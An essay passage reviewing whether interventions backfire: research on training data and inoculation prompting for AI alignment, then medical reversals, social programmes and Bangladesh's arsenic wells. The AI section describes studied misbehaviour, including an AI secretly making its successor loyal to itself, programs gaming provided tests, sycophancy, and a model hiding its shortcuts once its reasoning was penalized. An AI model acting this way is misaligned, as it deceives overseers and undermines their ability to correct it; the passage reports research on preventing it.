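Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this on models with 6.9 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading systems. They wrote 4,174 questions that each describe a situation and offer a good and a bad action. In one, an AI designing its successor can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. For 2,671 of the questions, they generated thousands of documents about AIs behaving badly or well in similar situations, and added either the bad examples or the good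 ones to the training text. The table gives the percentage of bad choices on those 2,671 questions.

| Change to the training text | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 35 |
| Most text about AI removed | 31 | 31 |
| Misaligned AI added throughout | 51 | 27 |
| Misaligned AI added in midtraining only | 67 | 45 |
| Misaligned AI added at the very end | 74 | 46 |
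| Well-behaved AI added throughout | 9 | 13 |
| Well-behaved AI added in midtraining only | 6 | 24 |
| Well-behaved AI added at the very end | 1 | 15 |

The figures before post-training give the reversal argument some support. Adding documents about misaligned AI throughout training raised the rate of bad choices from 45 to 51 per cent, but on the other 1,503 questions, which had no matching documents, the rate stayed at 40 per cent. Removing text about AI had a larger effect, lowering the rate of bad choices to 31 per cent. But the filter took out about 9 per cent of the pretraining data, including general discussion of AI and fiction about evil robots, so we can't tell from this result how much harm the warnings did.

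Post-training then reversed the result. The model that had trained on documents about misaligned AI throughout made bad choices 27 per cent of the time, compared with 35 per cent for the ordinary model. On the questions without matching documents, the figures were 19 and 29 per cent. The improvement disappeared when the documents came late. Models that got them only in midtraining or at the very end made bad choices about 45 per cent of the time, even though they had trained on less than a tenth as much of this text.

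Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may make bad behaviour easier for post-training to target, but they don't have a full explanation. They could afford only one training run per condition, at about $35,000 a model, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

Text about well-behaved AI largely had the intended effect, and it also helped on the questions without matching documents, but it lowered average scores on tests of general ability by 2 to 4 percentage points. Fiction with a kindly AI character, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* in which Huck has a steadfast AI companion, helped much less than documents about specific dangerous situations. In many of the effective documents, the AI considers the bad option and rejects it, so the experiment doesn't support hiding bad behaviour from models altogether.

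### Toxic text that makes a model easier to correct

The idea that early exposure can help came partly from *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025). Developers often filter hateful and abusive text out of pretraining data because they expect it to make the model toxic. Li and colleagues pretrained versions of a small model, Olmo-1B, on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an online forum known for abuse. They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic and scored the toxicity of the output from 0 to 100.

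| Correction | Clean text only | 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| An instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on pairs of better and worse answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

(Steering means shifting the model's internal activity away from toxicity while it writes.)

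Without correction, the toxic data makes the model about 8 points more toxic, as usually predicted. After every correction in the table, the model trained with the toxic data is less toxic than the one trained without it. Li and colleagues think this is because a model trained on little toxic text doesn't represent toxicity separately from unrelated concepts, which makes it hard for a correction to target toxicity alone. In support of this, they found that simple classifiers could detect toxic text more accurately from the internal activity of a model that had trained on 4chan.

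There is almost no benefit, less than 2 points, when the correction is fine-tuning on example answers. The benefit is also smaller if there is too much toxic text. With training on pairs of answers, toxicity was lowest when 15 per cent of the data came from 4chan and rose again at 20 per cent. Strong steering gave the best score but made the models noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text, and the model trained with toxic data got worse by more. Developers who release open weights have another reason for caution, because users may be able to undo the correction and get back the more toxic model.

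*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that removing individual medical words and word fragments from the pretraining data made it easier to train a model to refuse medical requests later, while removing whole documents made it harder. Li and colleagues' finding is therefore not a general argument against filtering. One proposed explanation for why removing words helped is that the model only has to distinguish familiar material from unfamiliar, which is simpler than recognising abuse.

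### Asking for the bad behaviour

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow fault, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave badly in unrelated conversations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Tice and colleagues found that their documents about well-behaved AI didn't prevent it. In an artificial setting, *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) varied the share of misaligned material in pretraining. A larger share had little effect on how far misalignment spread from easy tasks but made it spread further from hard ones.

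Another remedy, inoculation prompting, can reduce a bad behaviour by asking for it during fine-tuning, although the request might seem likely to make the behaviour worse. Researchers add the instruction to the training examples and leave it out when they use the model. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the method with maths answers written in Spanish and capital letters. A model fine-tuned on them normally picks up both habits. When every example included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", GPT-4.1 still often used capitals afterwards but answered in English. The instruction already accounted for the Spanish, so training put less pressure on the model to change its general behaviour.

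They then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on three sets of examples that cause emergent misalignment, with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". These models misbehaved much less in unrelated conversations than models fine-tuned without the instruction, though they still learned the narrow fault. In the tests with insecure code, a similar-looking instruction that didn't mention the fault did not reduce this misbehavior.

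Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, found similar benefits in four settings with smaller models. In one, they trained a model entirely on programs that cheat by passing only the test provided. With two of four inoculation instructions, the model wrote correct programs more often after training than before. All four instructions also worked better than training normally and then telling the model to behave well. But the method can depend on small details of wording. When they tried it against sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong), changing "Behave as if" to "Respond as if" in one instruction removed much of the benefit.

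Researchers found that the method worked before they agreed on why. In a discussion of *Inoculation prompting*, a post about the research, one project member said the original theory, that the instruction turns cheating into obedience and so the model doesn't learn to disobey, was probably wrong. The member now thought the method works because the instruction makes the model behave worse than the training examples, so training doesn't strengthen its bad tendencies.

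### Where inoculation holds up and where it fails

*Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports a successful replication. Strong inoculation cut emergent misalignment from about 7 per cent to 0.2 or 0.3 per cent in three models of 6.9 billion parameters, two of them pretrained on text about well-behaved AI. Instructions that asked for the bad behaviour also worked better than placebo instructions.

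The results on sycophancy held up less well. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* describes a maths test like the one Wichers and colleagues used, rebuilt so that models couldn't learn a shortcut. On this test, inoculation rarely led a model to reject the user's mistake and give the right answer, which suggests that stopping a bad behaviour is easier than replacing it with a good one.

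Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, point out that any fixed instruction during training can teach a model to show what it learned only when that instruction is present. This may explain part of the apparent benefit of inoculation prompting, and it can make useful habits disappear along with bad ones. They couldn't determine how much of the benefit it explains, but say the amount seems to vary a lot with the set-up. Placebo instructions failed in some experiments, which suggests that this effect isn't the whole explanation.

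A habit that is absent from most of a model's conversations can still appear in those that resemble its training. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) found this after inoculation, and also after mixing good examples into the training data or adding them later. One experiment fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on harmless facts that together matched Hitler's biography, then tested it under conditions that tend to bring out that persona. Without inoculation, the model gave misaligned answers 11 per cent of the time. With inoculation, the rate was 6 per cent, but it rose to 13 per cent when the instruction used in training was present.

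Whether inoculation helps overall then depends on how often such conditions occur. If the ordinary model's rate is 11 per cent in both situations, inoculation reduces misaligned answers as long as the instruction is present in less than about 71 per cent of conversations, since 6 + 0.71 × 7 is about 11. The threshold is much lower, at about 31 per cent, if we instead measure how often the model said its name was Hitler. The ordinary model did so 31 per cent of the time, while the inoculated one did so almost never without the instruction and nearly always with it.

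This problem may be smaller with the methods companies use. Dubiński and colleagues found that training a model on its own answers reduced the hidden misbehaviour in GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1, but not reliably in Qwen3-32B. Including written reasoning in the training examples also helped, but neither change removed the problem. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports that moving inoculation to an earlier stage of training did not remove it either.

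Other follow-ups suggest ways to limit the damage. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) finds that when only the bad examples are inoculated, missing some of them weakens the protection, but including some good ones by mistake matters little. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) finds that a model's internal activity is a better predictor than the prompt's wording of when the old behaviour will return, which might help developers design better tests.

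Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that accidentally penalizing a model's written reasoning made the model discuss shortcuts less openly, but this didn't show that it took fewer shortcuts.

### From a model to a policy

Experiments like these are quicker than most ways of finding out whether an intervention helps. Each of Li and colleagues' pretraining runs took less than 12 hours. A full training run for Tice and colleagues took about 20,000 chip-hours, or a little over three days on 256 chips. Researchers can therefore often test within weeks whether a kind of training data makes models better or worse.

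Testing also seems worthwhile, because the results are hard to predict from the data alone. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) contains more than 5,000 questions about which faults a model will develop after fine-tuning on a given set of examples. Leading AI models did poorly when asked directly. A more elaborate method scored well above chance, but was not accurate enough to reliably guide the choice of training data.

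The answer still applies only to a particular model, stage of training and test. If Tice and colleagues had stopped before post-training, they would have reached the opposite conclusion about adding misalignment stories throughout. A company can repeat the test on its own model with its own methods, but it has to choose situations that resemble real use, which is hard to foresee.

Turning such a result into advice for people is much harder. Even if further experiments confirmed that recent writing about misaligned AI makes models behave worse, safety researchers couldn't conclude that they should stop publishing. Their writing also affects lawmakers, funders and other researchers, and developers could filter it out of training data or add text about well-behaved AI.

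An institution or a movement also changes what other people do, and researchers can't observe the same world without it for comparison. Even inoculation prompting can have effects beyond the model. If a company releases a dangerous system earlier because its test results improved, the method could do harm in the way Dai describes, and no test of the model itself would detect that harm.

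## How often medical treatments turn out useless or harmful

Nobody knows how common reversals are in AI strategy, but we can count them in medicine. Doctors have tested thousands of their beliefs in randomised trials, which assign patients to treatments by chance so that the groups should differ only in the treatment. Several teams have searched the journals to count how many of those beliefs the trials supported.

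### How many established practices fail

A medical reversal is a finding that an established medical practice is no better than an earlier or lesser one. Prasad, Vandross and colleagues (2013), in *A decade of reversal*, read all 2,044 original articles that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published from 2001 to 2010. Of the 363 articles that tested a practice already in use, 146 (40.2 per cent) reported reversals, 138 (38.0 per cent) reaffirmed the practice and 79 were inconclusive.

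*A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) found 396 medical reversals in *JAMA*, the *Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The paper gives this as 13 per cent of the 3,017 randomised trials it covered, but 1,373 of those trials tested new practices, which can't undergo a medical reversal. Among the 1,644 trials of established practices, the rate is 24 per cent. The count excludes 19 apparent reversals that systematic reviews, which gather all the studies on a question, contradicted. Reviews confirmed 209 of the 396 reversals and were inconclusive on 109, while the other 78 had no review.

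The rate was lower still in cancer medicine. *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* found 64 reversals among 495 trials of established practices, or 13 per cent.

The highest figure, 54 per cent, comes from a master's thesis, *Evidence Reversal* (Qureshi, 2017). It examined 611 randomised trials of established practices and found that 331 contradicted what doctors had believed. Excluding the 52 practices that turned out better than expected lowers the figure to 46 per cent.

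| Journals and years | Trials or articles on established practices | Practice did worse than believed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| *New England Journal*, 2000–2016 | 611 | 279 | 46% |
| *New England Journal*, 2001–2010 | 363 | 146 | 40% |
| *JAMA* and *Lancet*, 2003–2017; *New England Journal*, 2011–2017 | 1,644 | 396 | 24% |
| Leading cancer journals, 2009–2018 | 495 | 64 | 13% |

The estimates vary partly because the studies used different definitions. Qureshi classed every trial as either a contradiction or a confirmation, whereas Prasad and colleagues classed more than a fifth of theirs as inconclusive. Herrera-Perez and colleagues counted a practice as established if guidelines recommended it or if doctors used it outside trials, even if few of them did.

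A trial can also miss a real benefit. Suppose that 70 out of 100 established practices work, and that each trial has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real benefit. The trials will then miss 14 of the working practices, so 44 practices will look useless when only 30 are. This may have happened with one of the reversals that Herrera-Perez and colleagues describe. In a trial of yearly mammograms for women in their forties, deaths from breast cancer were 17 per cent lower with screening, but the difference could have been due to chance. In 2024 the US Preventive Services Task Force, which advises on preventive care, recommended screening every two years from the age of 40.

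Poor trials don't seem to be the main source of reversals, though. Qureshi found that the odds of contradicting a practice were more than twice as high for the trials least open to bias as for those most open to bias. Trials that recruited their planned number of patients were about as likely to contradict a practice as the rest.

The rate doesn't seem to be falling either, since Qureshi found no clear trend between 2000 and 2016. But each year's trials test a different set of practices, so a steady rate may only mean that doctors keep finding new doubtful ones to test. A steady rate doesn't imply that the verdict on any particular practice will keep changing.

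### How many of the failures did harm

A practice that is no better than a cheaper or simpler one wastes money and needlessly exposes patients to side effects, but they may be no worse off than they would have been without it. Most medical reversals are of this kind, so the reversal rate is much higher than the rate at which treatments do more harm than good.

Qureshi gives the most direct breakdown. Of the 611 practices tested, 216 (35 per cent) were ineffective, or no better than an alternative that doctors had thought inferior. Another 63 (10 per cent) were harmful, though doctors had thought them beneficial. So when doctors had wrongly favoured a treatment, it was more than three times as likely to be ineffective or no better than the alternative as it was to be harmful.

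Herrera-Perez and colleagues give no such breakdown, but they summarise 20 of their reversals in enough detail to sort them. In 12, the practice was simply no better. For example, nicotine patches did not significantly help pregnant women stop smoking, and making intensive care staff wear gloves and gowns for every patient contact did not reduce the spread of two resistant bacteria.

In three others, the practice did not improve the main outcome and caused more complications. For example, doctors used to put long compression stockings on stroke patients to prevent blood clots in the legs. Clots formed in 10 per cent of patients with the stockings and 10.5 per cent of those without them. Adverse events occurred in 5 per cent of patients with the stockings and 1 per cent of those without them.

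Four of the 20 treatments worsened the outcome they were meant to improve. A machine for chest compressions was supposed to be steadier than a tiring paramedic, but 3.1 per cent of its patients left hospital with good brain function, compared with 7.5 per cent of those given manual compressions. In a weight-loss programme, people who also wore an activity tracker lost 3.5 kilograms in two years, while those without one lost 5.9. The remaining treatment, hormone therapy, had mixed effects.

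A fifth of the reversals were harmful if we count only the four that did worse, and about a third if we add the three with more complications. If the same shares hold for the 24 per cent of established practices that failed, about 5 to 8 per cent of the practices tested did harm. This estimate is rough because Herrera-Perez and colleagues chose the 20 examples for variety, not at random. Two of them concern the same practice, bypass surgery on a beating heart. One trial found more deaths after five years than with conventional surgery, and the other found no difference.

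"Harmful" in these counts often means worse than the alternative. The compression machine may well be better than no compressions, but paramedics can do compressions by hand, so using the machine left patients worse off.

### The drugs that suppressed the warning sign

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) is the classic case of a treatment that achieved its subgoal but defeated its purpose. People who have had a heart attack often have extra heartbeats that start in the lower chambers of the heart. Those with many are more likely to die suddenly, usually because the heart falls into a chaotic rhythm and stops pumping. Several drugs suppress the extra beats, and doctors prescribed them widely, believing they would also prevent the deaths.

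CAST tested three of these drugs, which *Towards understanding the de-adoption of low-value clinical practices* names as encainide, flecainide and moricizine. The investigators first gave each patient a drug and checked whether it suppressed the extra beats. Only patients who responded entered the main comparison, which randomly assigned them to stay on the drug or switch to a placebo. This design favored the drugs, because they had already worked as intended in every patient in the comparison.

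The investigators stopped the encainide and flecainide part of the trial early. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on those drugs had died (8.3 per cent), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5 per cent). That is about one extra death for every 21 patients treated.

The extra beats were a sign of damaged heart muscle, and suppressing them did not repair it. The drugs also slow the heart's electrical signal. In scarred muscle, a slower signal can circle back and set off the rhythm that doctors were trying to prevent. Patients' risk of death more than doubled, but discovering this took a trial that counted deaths, because a doctor who monitored the extra beats would have seen steady improvement.

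### Hormones, and a reversal that partly reversed

Hormone therapy replaces the oestrogen that women's bodies stop making at menopause. Doctors began using it in the 1940s. In the 1970s, studies linked oestrogen on its own to cancer of the womb lining, so doctors added a second hormone to counter that risk, and by the 1990s hormones were among the most commonly prescribed medicines. Many doctors hoped that they would also prevent heart disease, because observational studies had found a third to a half less of it in women who took them. (An observational study compares people who chose a treatment with people who didn't.)

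The Women's Health Initiative tested this hope by assigning 16,608 women aged 50 to 79 to the combined hormones or a placebo. It stopped the comparison in 2002 after about five years. For every 10,000 women treated for a year, the hormones caused about 7 cases of coronary heart disease, 8 strokes, 8 blood clots in the lungs and 8 invasive breast cancers. They prevented about 6 bowel cancers and 5 hip fractures. With 31 serious events caused and 11 prevented, the treatment would have done more good than harm only if the prevented events were, on average, almost three times as bad as the others.

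A common explanation for the error is that women who chose hormones tended to be richer and healthier already, so they would have had less heart disease anyway. Randomised trials removed that difference by assigning the treatment by chance.

The trial also enrolled women with an average age of 63, although women usually start taking hormones around menopause, at about 50. In 2007 the investigators combined this trial with a companion trial of oestrogen alone and divided the women by time since menopause. Compared with placebo, the rate of coronary heart disease was 24 per cent lower in women within ten years of menopause, 10 per cent higher in those 10 to 19 years past it, and 28 per cent higher in those 20 or more years past it. The reduction in the first group could have been due to chance, but the trend suggested that the effect depended on time since menopause. One hypothesis is that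 oestrogen helps keep healthy arteries clear but makes existing deposits more likely to break loose.

By 2017, after 18 years, about 27 per cent of the women had died, both among those who had taken hormones and among those who had not. A systematic review that Herrera-Perez and colleagues cite also found no effect on the risk of death. In November 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration announced that it would remove the warnings about heart disease, breast cancer and dementia from the boxed notice on hormone products.

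Whether hormone therapy does more good than harm therefore depends on who takes it and why. For a healthy 51-year-old with severe hot flushes, the benefits probably outweigh the risks, while a 70-year-old who starts it to protect her heart is probably making a mistake. The trial's average result was correct for its participants but a poor guide for many of the women who stopped treatment because of it.

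Observational studies can also correct mistakes. Experts once advised parents to put babies to sleep on their stomachs so they wouldn't choke on vomit. Large observational studies later found that this position raised the risk of sudden infant death.

### What Cochrane reviews find

All these counts start from practices that doctors already believed in. Cochrane, an international organisation that produces systematic reviews of health care, reviews a wider range of treatments. *Most healthcare interventions tested in Cochrane Reviews are not effective* (Howick, Koletsi and colleagues, 2022) covers 1,567 interventions from a random sample of these reviews, each compared with a placebo, no treatment or usual care. Only 87, or 5.6 per cent, had high-quality evidence of a benefit on the main outcome.

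It would be wrong to conclude that the other 94 per cent don't work, because for most of them the evidence was too weak to say. Only 158 interventions had high-quality evidence on the first-listed main outcome at all, and the 87 successes are 55 per cent of those. So when the evidence was good enough to give a firm answer, slightly more than half of the interventions clearly worked. An older count points the same way. According to *Cochrane systematic reviews as a source of information for practice and trials*, the authors of 48.5 per cent of 852 reviews judged at least one intervention effective. In 16.3 per cent they advised against an intervention or could not recommend it, and in 58 per cent they found the evidence insufficient. (The figures add up to more than 100 because many reviews cover several interventions.)

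Howick and colleagues also looked for harms. The reviews quantified harms for only 577 of the 1,567 interventions, and 127 of these had a statistically significant harm. That is 8.1 per cent of all the interventions but 22 per cent of those with data on harm. The true share with a significant harm could be near either figure, depending on how safe the unmeasured interventions are.

However, neither figure is an estimate of how often treatments do more harm than good. Howick and colleagues recorded the first harm that each review listed, without weighing it against the benefits, so a drug that saves lives but causes nausea would count as harmful. Only two of the 127 harms were deaths.

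### How often new treatments beat old ones

*New treatments compared to established treatments in randomized trials* (Djulbegovic, Kumar and colleagues, 2012) reports how often a new treatment beats the established one. This is the closer comparison for an AI policy that nobody has tried. The review covers 743 publicly funded trials involving almost 300,000 patients. It uses complete series of trials, published or not, to avoid the bias that arises when researchers publish only their successes.

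Slightly more than half of the new treatments did better than the established ones, and slightly less than half did worse. On average, the new treatments improved survival by about 5 per cent and the trials' main outcomes by about 10 per cent. Success was no more common at the end of the half-century the trials covered than at the beginning. Researchers have usually spent years on laboratory work and early tests before a trial, yet they could barely predict which treatment would do better.

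The trials' results are unpredictable partly by design. Cochrane's *New treatments versus established treatments in randomized trials* explains that assigning patients by chance is ethical only if people are unsure which treatment is better. A new treatment that everyone expected to be better or worse than the established one would never have entered the sample. "Worse" includes very small differences, and a new drug that does slightly worse than an established one may still be far better than nothing. Most of the trials were about cancer, and the whole sample made up less than 1 per cent of all randomised trials.

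Results also seem to depend on who pays for the trial. In an earlier analysis of published trials, which Djulbegovic and colleagues cite, new treatments did better than the alternative in 56 per cent of trials that governments and non-profit organisations sponsored, and in 74 per cent of those that companies sponsored. Companies may pick better treatments to test, but they may also compare them with weak alternatives or leave failures unpublished.

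### Which way the records are biased

Researchers rarely test practices that nobody doubts. No one runs a trial on whether surgeons should stop a severe haemorrhage, so treatments with dramatic benefits are largely missing from these counts. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 practices are doubtful and the other 800 are trusted, and that half of the doubtful ones and 5 per cent of the trusted ones are useless. Then 140 practices, or 14 per cent, are useless. If researchers test half of the doubtful practices but only one in 20 of the trusted ones, they will test 140 practices and find that 52 of them, or 37 per cent, are useless. In this invented example, the measured rate is close to that of Prasad and colleagues but more than twice the true rate.

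Leading journals may exaggerate the rate further, since a trial that overturns common practice makes a more interesting article than one that confirms it. Herrera-Perez and colleagues acknowledge that editors' choices could have affected their list. But companies have little reason to retest a product that already sells, so some useless products may not have been retested. Companies alone funded 9 per cent of the reversal studies, whereas industry paid for between 35 and 49 per cent of the trials in a large American registry.

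Missing data on harms lead to underestimates of how often treatments are harmful. In Howick and colleagues' sample, reviews gave figures on harm for 53 per cent of drugs but only 11 per cent of behavioural and psychological treatments. Many trials are also too small to detect rare harms or too short to detect harms that appear slowly.

Some of the evidence is not genuine. *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem* (2025) examined systematic reviews that included trials later retracted. According to the summary in *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* (2026), these trials had changed the direction of the combined effect in 8.4 per cent of the affected analyses. Some of those effects were probably close to zero, so a small change could reverse their sign. But 157 clinical guidelines drew on reviews that the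 retracted trials had substantially distorted, and only 5 per cent of the affected reviews were corrected.

Guidelines can also be slow to follow the evidence. *Positive single-center randomized trials and subsequent multicenter randomized trials* (2023) looked at intensive-care treatments that had saved lives in a trial at one hospital and were later tested at several. Guidelines initially recommended or suggested seven of them based on the single-hospital trials. They have since dropped two but still suggest the other five, even though the larger trials found no effect on deaths.

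A defensible estimate is that 15 to 35 per cent of established practices tested in randomised trials in leading general journals are useless, meaning no better than something simpler, cheaper or older, and that another 5 to 10 per cent are harmful. The lower ends come from the three-journal count and its 20 examples, and the upper ends from Qureshi. The range for useless practices is probably too high for medicine as a whole, because researchers mostly test practices they doubt. The range for harmful practices could be too high for the same reason, or too low because some harms go unrecorded.

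## How often aid and social programmes turn out useless or harmful

Governments, charities and schools test their programmes much less often than doctors test treatments, but there are now enough trials to count the results. Most of the programmes tested made little measurable difference. Clear harm is uncommon, although several of the main collections of trials group harmful programmes with those that had no effect.

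### What the collections of trials show

*How Much Can We Generalize From Impact Evaluations?* (Vivalt 2020) compares studies of development programmes such as cash transfers, deworming and bed nets. A 2014 draft of the paper reports that, for the average programme and outcome, 37 per cent of studies found a significant benefit (one too large to put down easily to chance), 58 per cent found no significant effect, and 5 per cent found significant harm. So about 12 per cent of the significant results were harmful.

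The true share of harmful programmes could be lower or higher than 5 per cent. By the usual standard of significance, 2.5 per cent of studies of a programme with no effect will show significant harm by chance. But a small study can easily miss a real harm, and its result is then counted in the 58 per cent.

A programme's success in one place is a surprisingly weak guide to its results in the next. After a study with a significant benefit, the draft gives a 61 per cent chance that the next study finds no significant effect and a 7 per cent chance that it finds significant harm. *Generalisability*, an online guide to trial design, reports that in the published version, which covers 635 papers and 20 types of programme, one study correctly predicts the sign of another 61 per cent of the time. If every study had the same probability p of a positive result, two studies would agree with probability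 p² + (1 − p)², which equals 61 per cent when p is about 73 per cent. Always guessing "positive" would then be right 73 per cent of the time, more often than copying the sign of an earlier study.

Having 27 per cent negative results doesn't mean that 27 per cent of the programmes were harmful, since many of those results are close to zero. Vivalt's slides give a slightly better figure for predicting the sign of a result, 67 per cent. They attribute only 9 per cent of the variation in results to sampling. The rest reflects differences in the programmes, the places and how researchers studied them. Programmes run by governments also had smaller effects than those run by academics or charities, so a successful pilot may have a smaller effect when a ministry takes it over.

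Admirers of microcredit (small loans to poor people) expected it to end poverty, while critics thought it trapped borrowers in debt. Both groups overestimated its effects. Banerjee, Karlan and Zinman summarised six randomised trials in 2015 and found modest benefits at most, with no strong evidence of either a large fall in poverty or widespread harm.

Education trials have found small effects too. In *Rigorous Large-Scale Educational RCTs are Often Uninformative*, Lortie-Forgues and Inglis (2019) reanalysed 141 large trials commissioned by two funders in Britain and the United States, with more than 1.2 million pupils in total. The average benefit was 0.06 standard deviations. According to Loughborough University's *Uninformative trials and their causes*, this means a random pupil from the programme group would outscore a random pupil from the comparison group 51.7 per cent of the time,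 compared with 50 per cent if the programme did nothing.

The average margin of uncertainty was 0.30 standard deviations wide, so a trial that found the average effect of 0.06 couldn't rule out a harm of 0.09 or a benefit of 0.21. The summary figures don't show how many programmes were harmful, and the number can't be calculated from the average alone because it depends on how much the true effects vary. If the true effects follow a bell curve around 0.06 with a standard deviation of 0.03, about 2 per cent of programmes do harm. The share rises to 16 per cent with a standard deviation of 0.06, and to 27 per cent with 0.1.

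*Cause, Effect, and the Structure of the Social World* (Stevenson, 2023) found that most criminal justice reforms tested in good trials had little lasting effect. In Social Science Space's *Megan Stevenson on Why Interventions in the Criminal Justice System Don't Work*, she described reviewing 50 or 60 years of trials of everything from boot camps to cognitive behavioural therapy. She attributes the weak results to stabilising forces that push people back toward the path they were already on.

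Other researchers disagreed mainly about how discouraging this is. In Vital City, *The Hubris of Social Scientists* accepts Stevenson's core claim and extends it to other fields, while *The Case for Optimism* warns against giving up on trials. Some critics said she had neglected "hot-spot" policing, which concentrates officers on the street corners with the most crime. According to the National Criminal Justice Association, she replied that she had included it and had described its effects as small, as the leading experts had.

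Stevenson's abstract doesn't separate useless programmes from harmful ones. But the forces she describes, which return people to their old path, should undo damage as well as improvement, so limited programmes should rarely do lasting harm.

### Three programmes that seem to have done harm

In "Scared Straight" programmes, teenagers at risk of committing crimes visit a prison, where inmates describe life there in frightening detail. A 1978 documentary about Rahway State Prison in New Jersey made the idea famous and presented it as a great success. James Finckenauer then ran a trial with 81 young people. Within six months, 41 per cent of those who had visited the prison had committed a new offence, compared with 11 per cent of those who hadn't.

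Some of the agencies that referred the teenagers didn't follow the random assignment, so this trial is weak evidence on its own. But Petrosino and colleagues found nine randomised trials for their Cochrane review, updated in 2013. In the seven with usable figures on reoffending, the visits multiplied the odds of a new offence by about 1.7. If 30 out of 100 teenagers would have offended without a visit, about 42 would offend after one. The documentary had no comparison group, and most teenagers don't commit a crime in any given few months, so even a harmful visit could seem to prevent crime.

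The Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study began in Massachusetts in 1939 with 506 boys. Researchers paired the boys by background and temperament, then tossed a coin to decide which of each pair would get help. For about five years, counsellors visited the chosen boys, arranged tutoring and medical care, and sent many of them to summer camp. An evaluation soon afterwards found no reduction in delinquency.

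Joan McCord traced the men about 30 years after the programme ended. Those who had been helped showed more signs of alcoholism and serious mental illness, and tended to die younger. About two thirds of them said the programme had been good for them, but none of McCord's objective measures showed that it had improved their lives. She later found the harm concentrated among boys who had gone to camp more than once, perhaps because they learned bad habits from one another. McCord compared the groups on many outcomes, so some differences may have arisen by chance. In 2019 Brandon Welsh and colleagues, who had traced nearly all the men, found no overall difference in mortality.

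Many schools in Tennessee had more applicants for the state's free pre-kindergarten classes than places, and researchers assigned the places at random. Durkin, Lipsey and colleagues (2022) followed 2,990 children from low-income families. In a smaller group who were tested, those who attended were ahead at the end of the pre-kindergarten year, but the others had caught up by the end of kindergarten. In sixth grade, at about age 12, the children who had been offered places had lower state test scores and more disciplinary offences than those who had not, and more of them were in special education.

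Preschool may still be beneficial in general. Gray-Lobe, Pathak and Walters studied a lottery for places in Boston's public preschools. They found no detectable effect on state test scores, but the children who attended were more likely to finish high school and go to college. Evaluators would have judged Boston's preschools useless if they had looked only at test scores, and Tennessee's a success if they had stopped after the first year.

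### The tube wells of Bangladesh

Bostrom's deliberation ladders are thought experiments, but people in Bangladesh acted on each step of a real one. From the 1970s to the 1990s, the government, UNICEF and others paid for an estimated 8.6 million shallow tube wells, which are narrow pipes sunk into the groundwater, usually with a hand pump on top. The wells were meant to let families stop drinking from ponds and rivers, which spread cholera and dysentery. At least 94 per cent of rural Bangladeshis switched to groundwater.

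Infant deaths from diarrhoea in Bangladesh fell from as many as 36 per 1,000 births in the 1970s to 13, according to Wu, van Geen and colleagues (2011), in *Increase in Diarrheal Disease Associated with Arsenic Mitigation in Bangladesh*. They doubt that tubewells caused most of the fall, because treatment, sanitation and nutrition improved over the same period. *Effects of Source- versus Household Contamination of Tubewell Water on Child Diarrhea* adds that studies in the 1970s did not find less cholera or diarrhoea among people who used the wells, so the wells' health benefit was less certain than it seemed.

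In the 1990s people realised that many of the wells contained arsenic, which occurs naturally in the ground. *Evaluating Strategies to Reduce Arsenic Poisoning in South Asia*, by Krupoff, Mobarak and van Geen, cites an estimate that arsenic causes 6 per cent of all deaths in the country, mainly through heart disease. It also reports that by 2005 testers had painted 1.4 million unsafe wells red and 3.5 million safe ones green. People were now advised to stop using the red wells, and about a fifth of the population changed where they got their water. Some went to a neighbour's green well, some to deep wells that reach below the arsenic, and some back to ponds and rivers.

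*Throwing the Baby out with the Drinking Water* (Buchmann, Field and colleagues, 2019) reversed the advice again, arguing that abandoning the red wells had killed children. Apart from the arsenic, a backyard well gives fairly clean water that a family can drink at once, while water from further away stands in containers, where dirty hands and cups contaminate it. The study covered 12,277 children in Barisal, a district with heavy arsenic contamination. Arsenic levels differ unpredictably between wells a few dozen metres apart, so neighbours with and without arsenic in their wells were otherwise similar. The study compared how child mortality changed in the two groups after the testing campaign (a difference-in-differences method).

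Before the campaign, death rates in the two groups had moved together. Afterwards, children in households with contaminated wells were 5.2 percentage points more likely to die before the age of five (margin of error about 1.4 to 8.9 points), an increase of 46 per cent on a base of 11.1 per cent. The increase in deaths in the first year of life could have been due to chance. Two checks support the explanation that the advice to switch wells mattered, rather than the arsenic. Arsenic levels well above the safety limit made no further difference to death rates, and deaths did not measurably rise where deep wells were close by.

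The size of the effect is harder to believe than its direction. In 2003, before anyone had measured it, Lokuge and colleagues predicted that abandoning shallow wells would raise a household's risk of diarrhoeal disease by 20 per cent. Diarrhoea caused about a quarter of deaths under five, so that would add 5 per cent to child deaths, a ninth of the 46 per cent increase that Buchmann and colleagues found. For diarrhoea alone to explain that increase, deaths from it would have had to almost triple. Field, Glennerster and Hussam (2011), in an early draft under the same title, estimated the increase at 27 per cent.

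### Whether the switch did more harm than good

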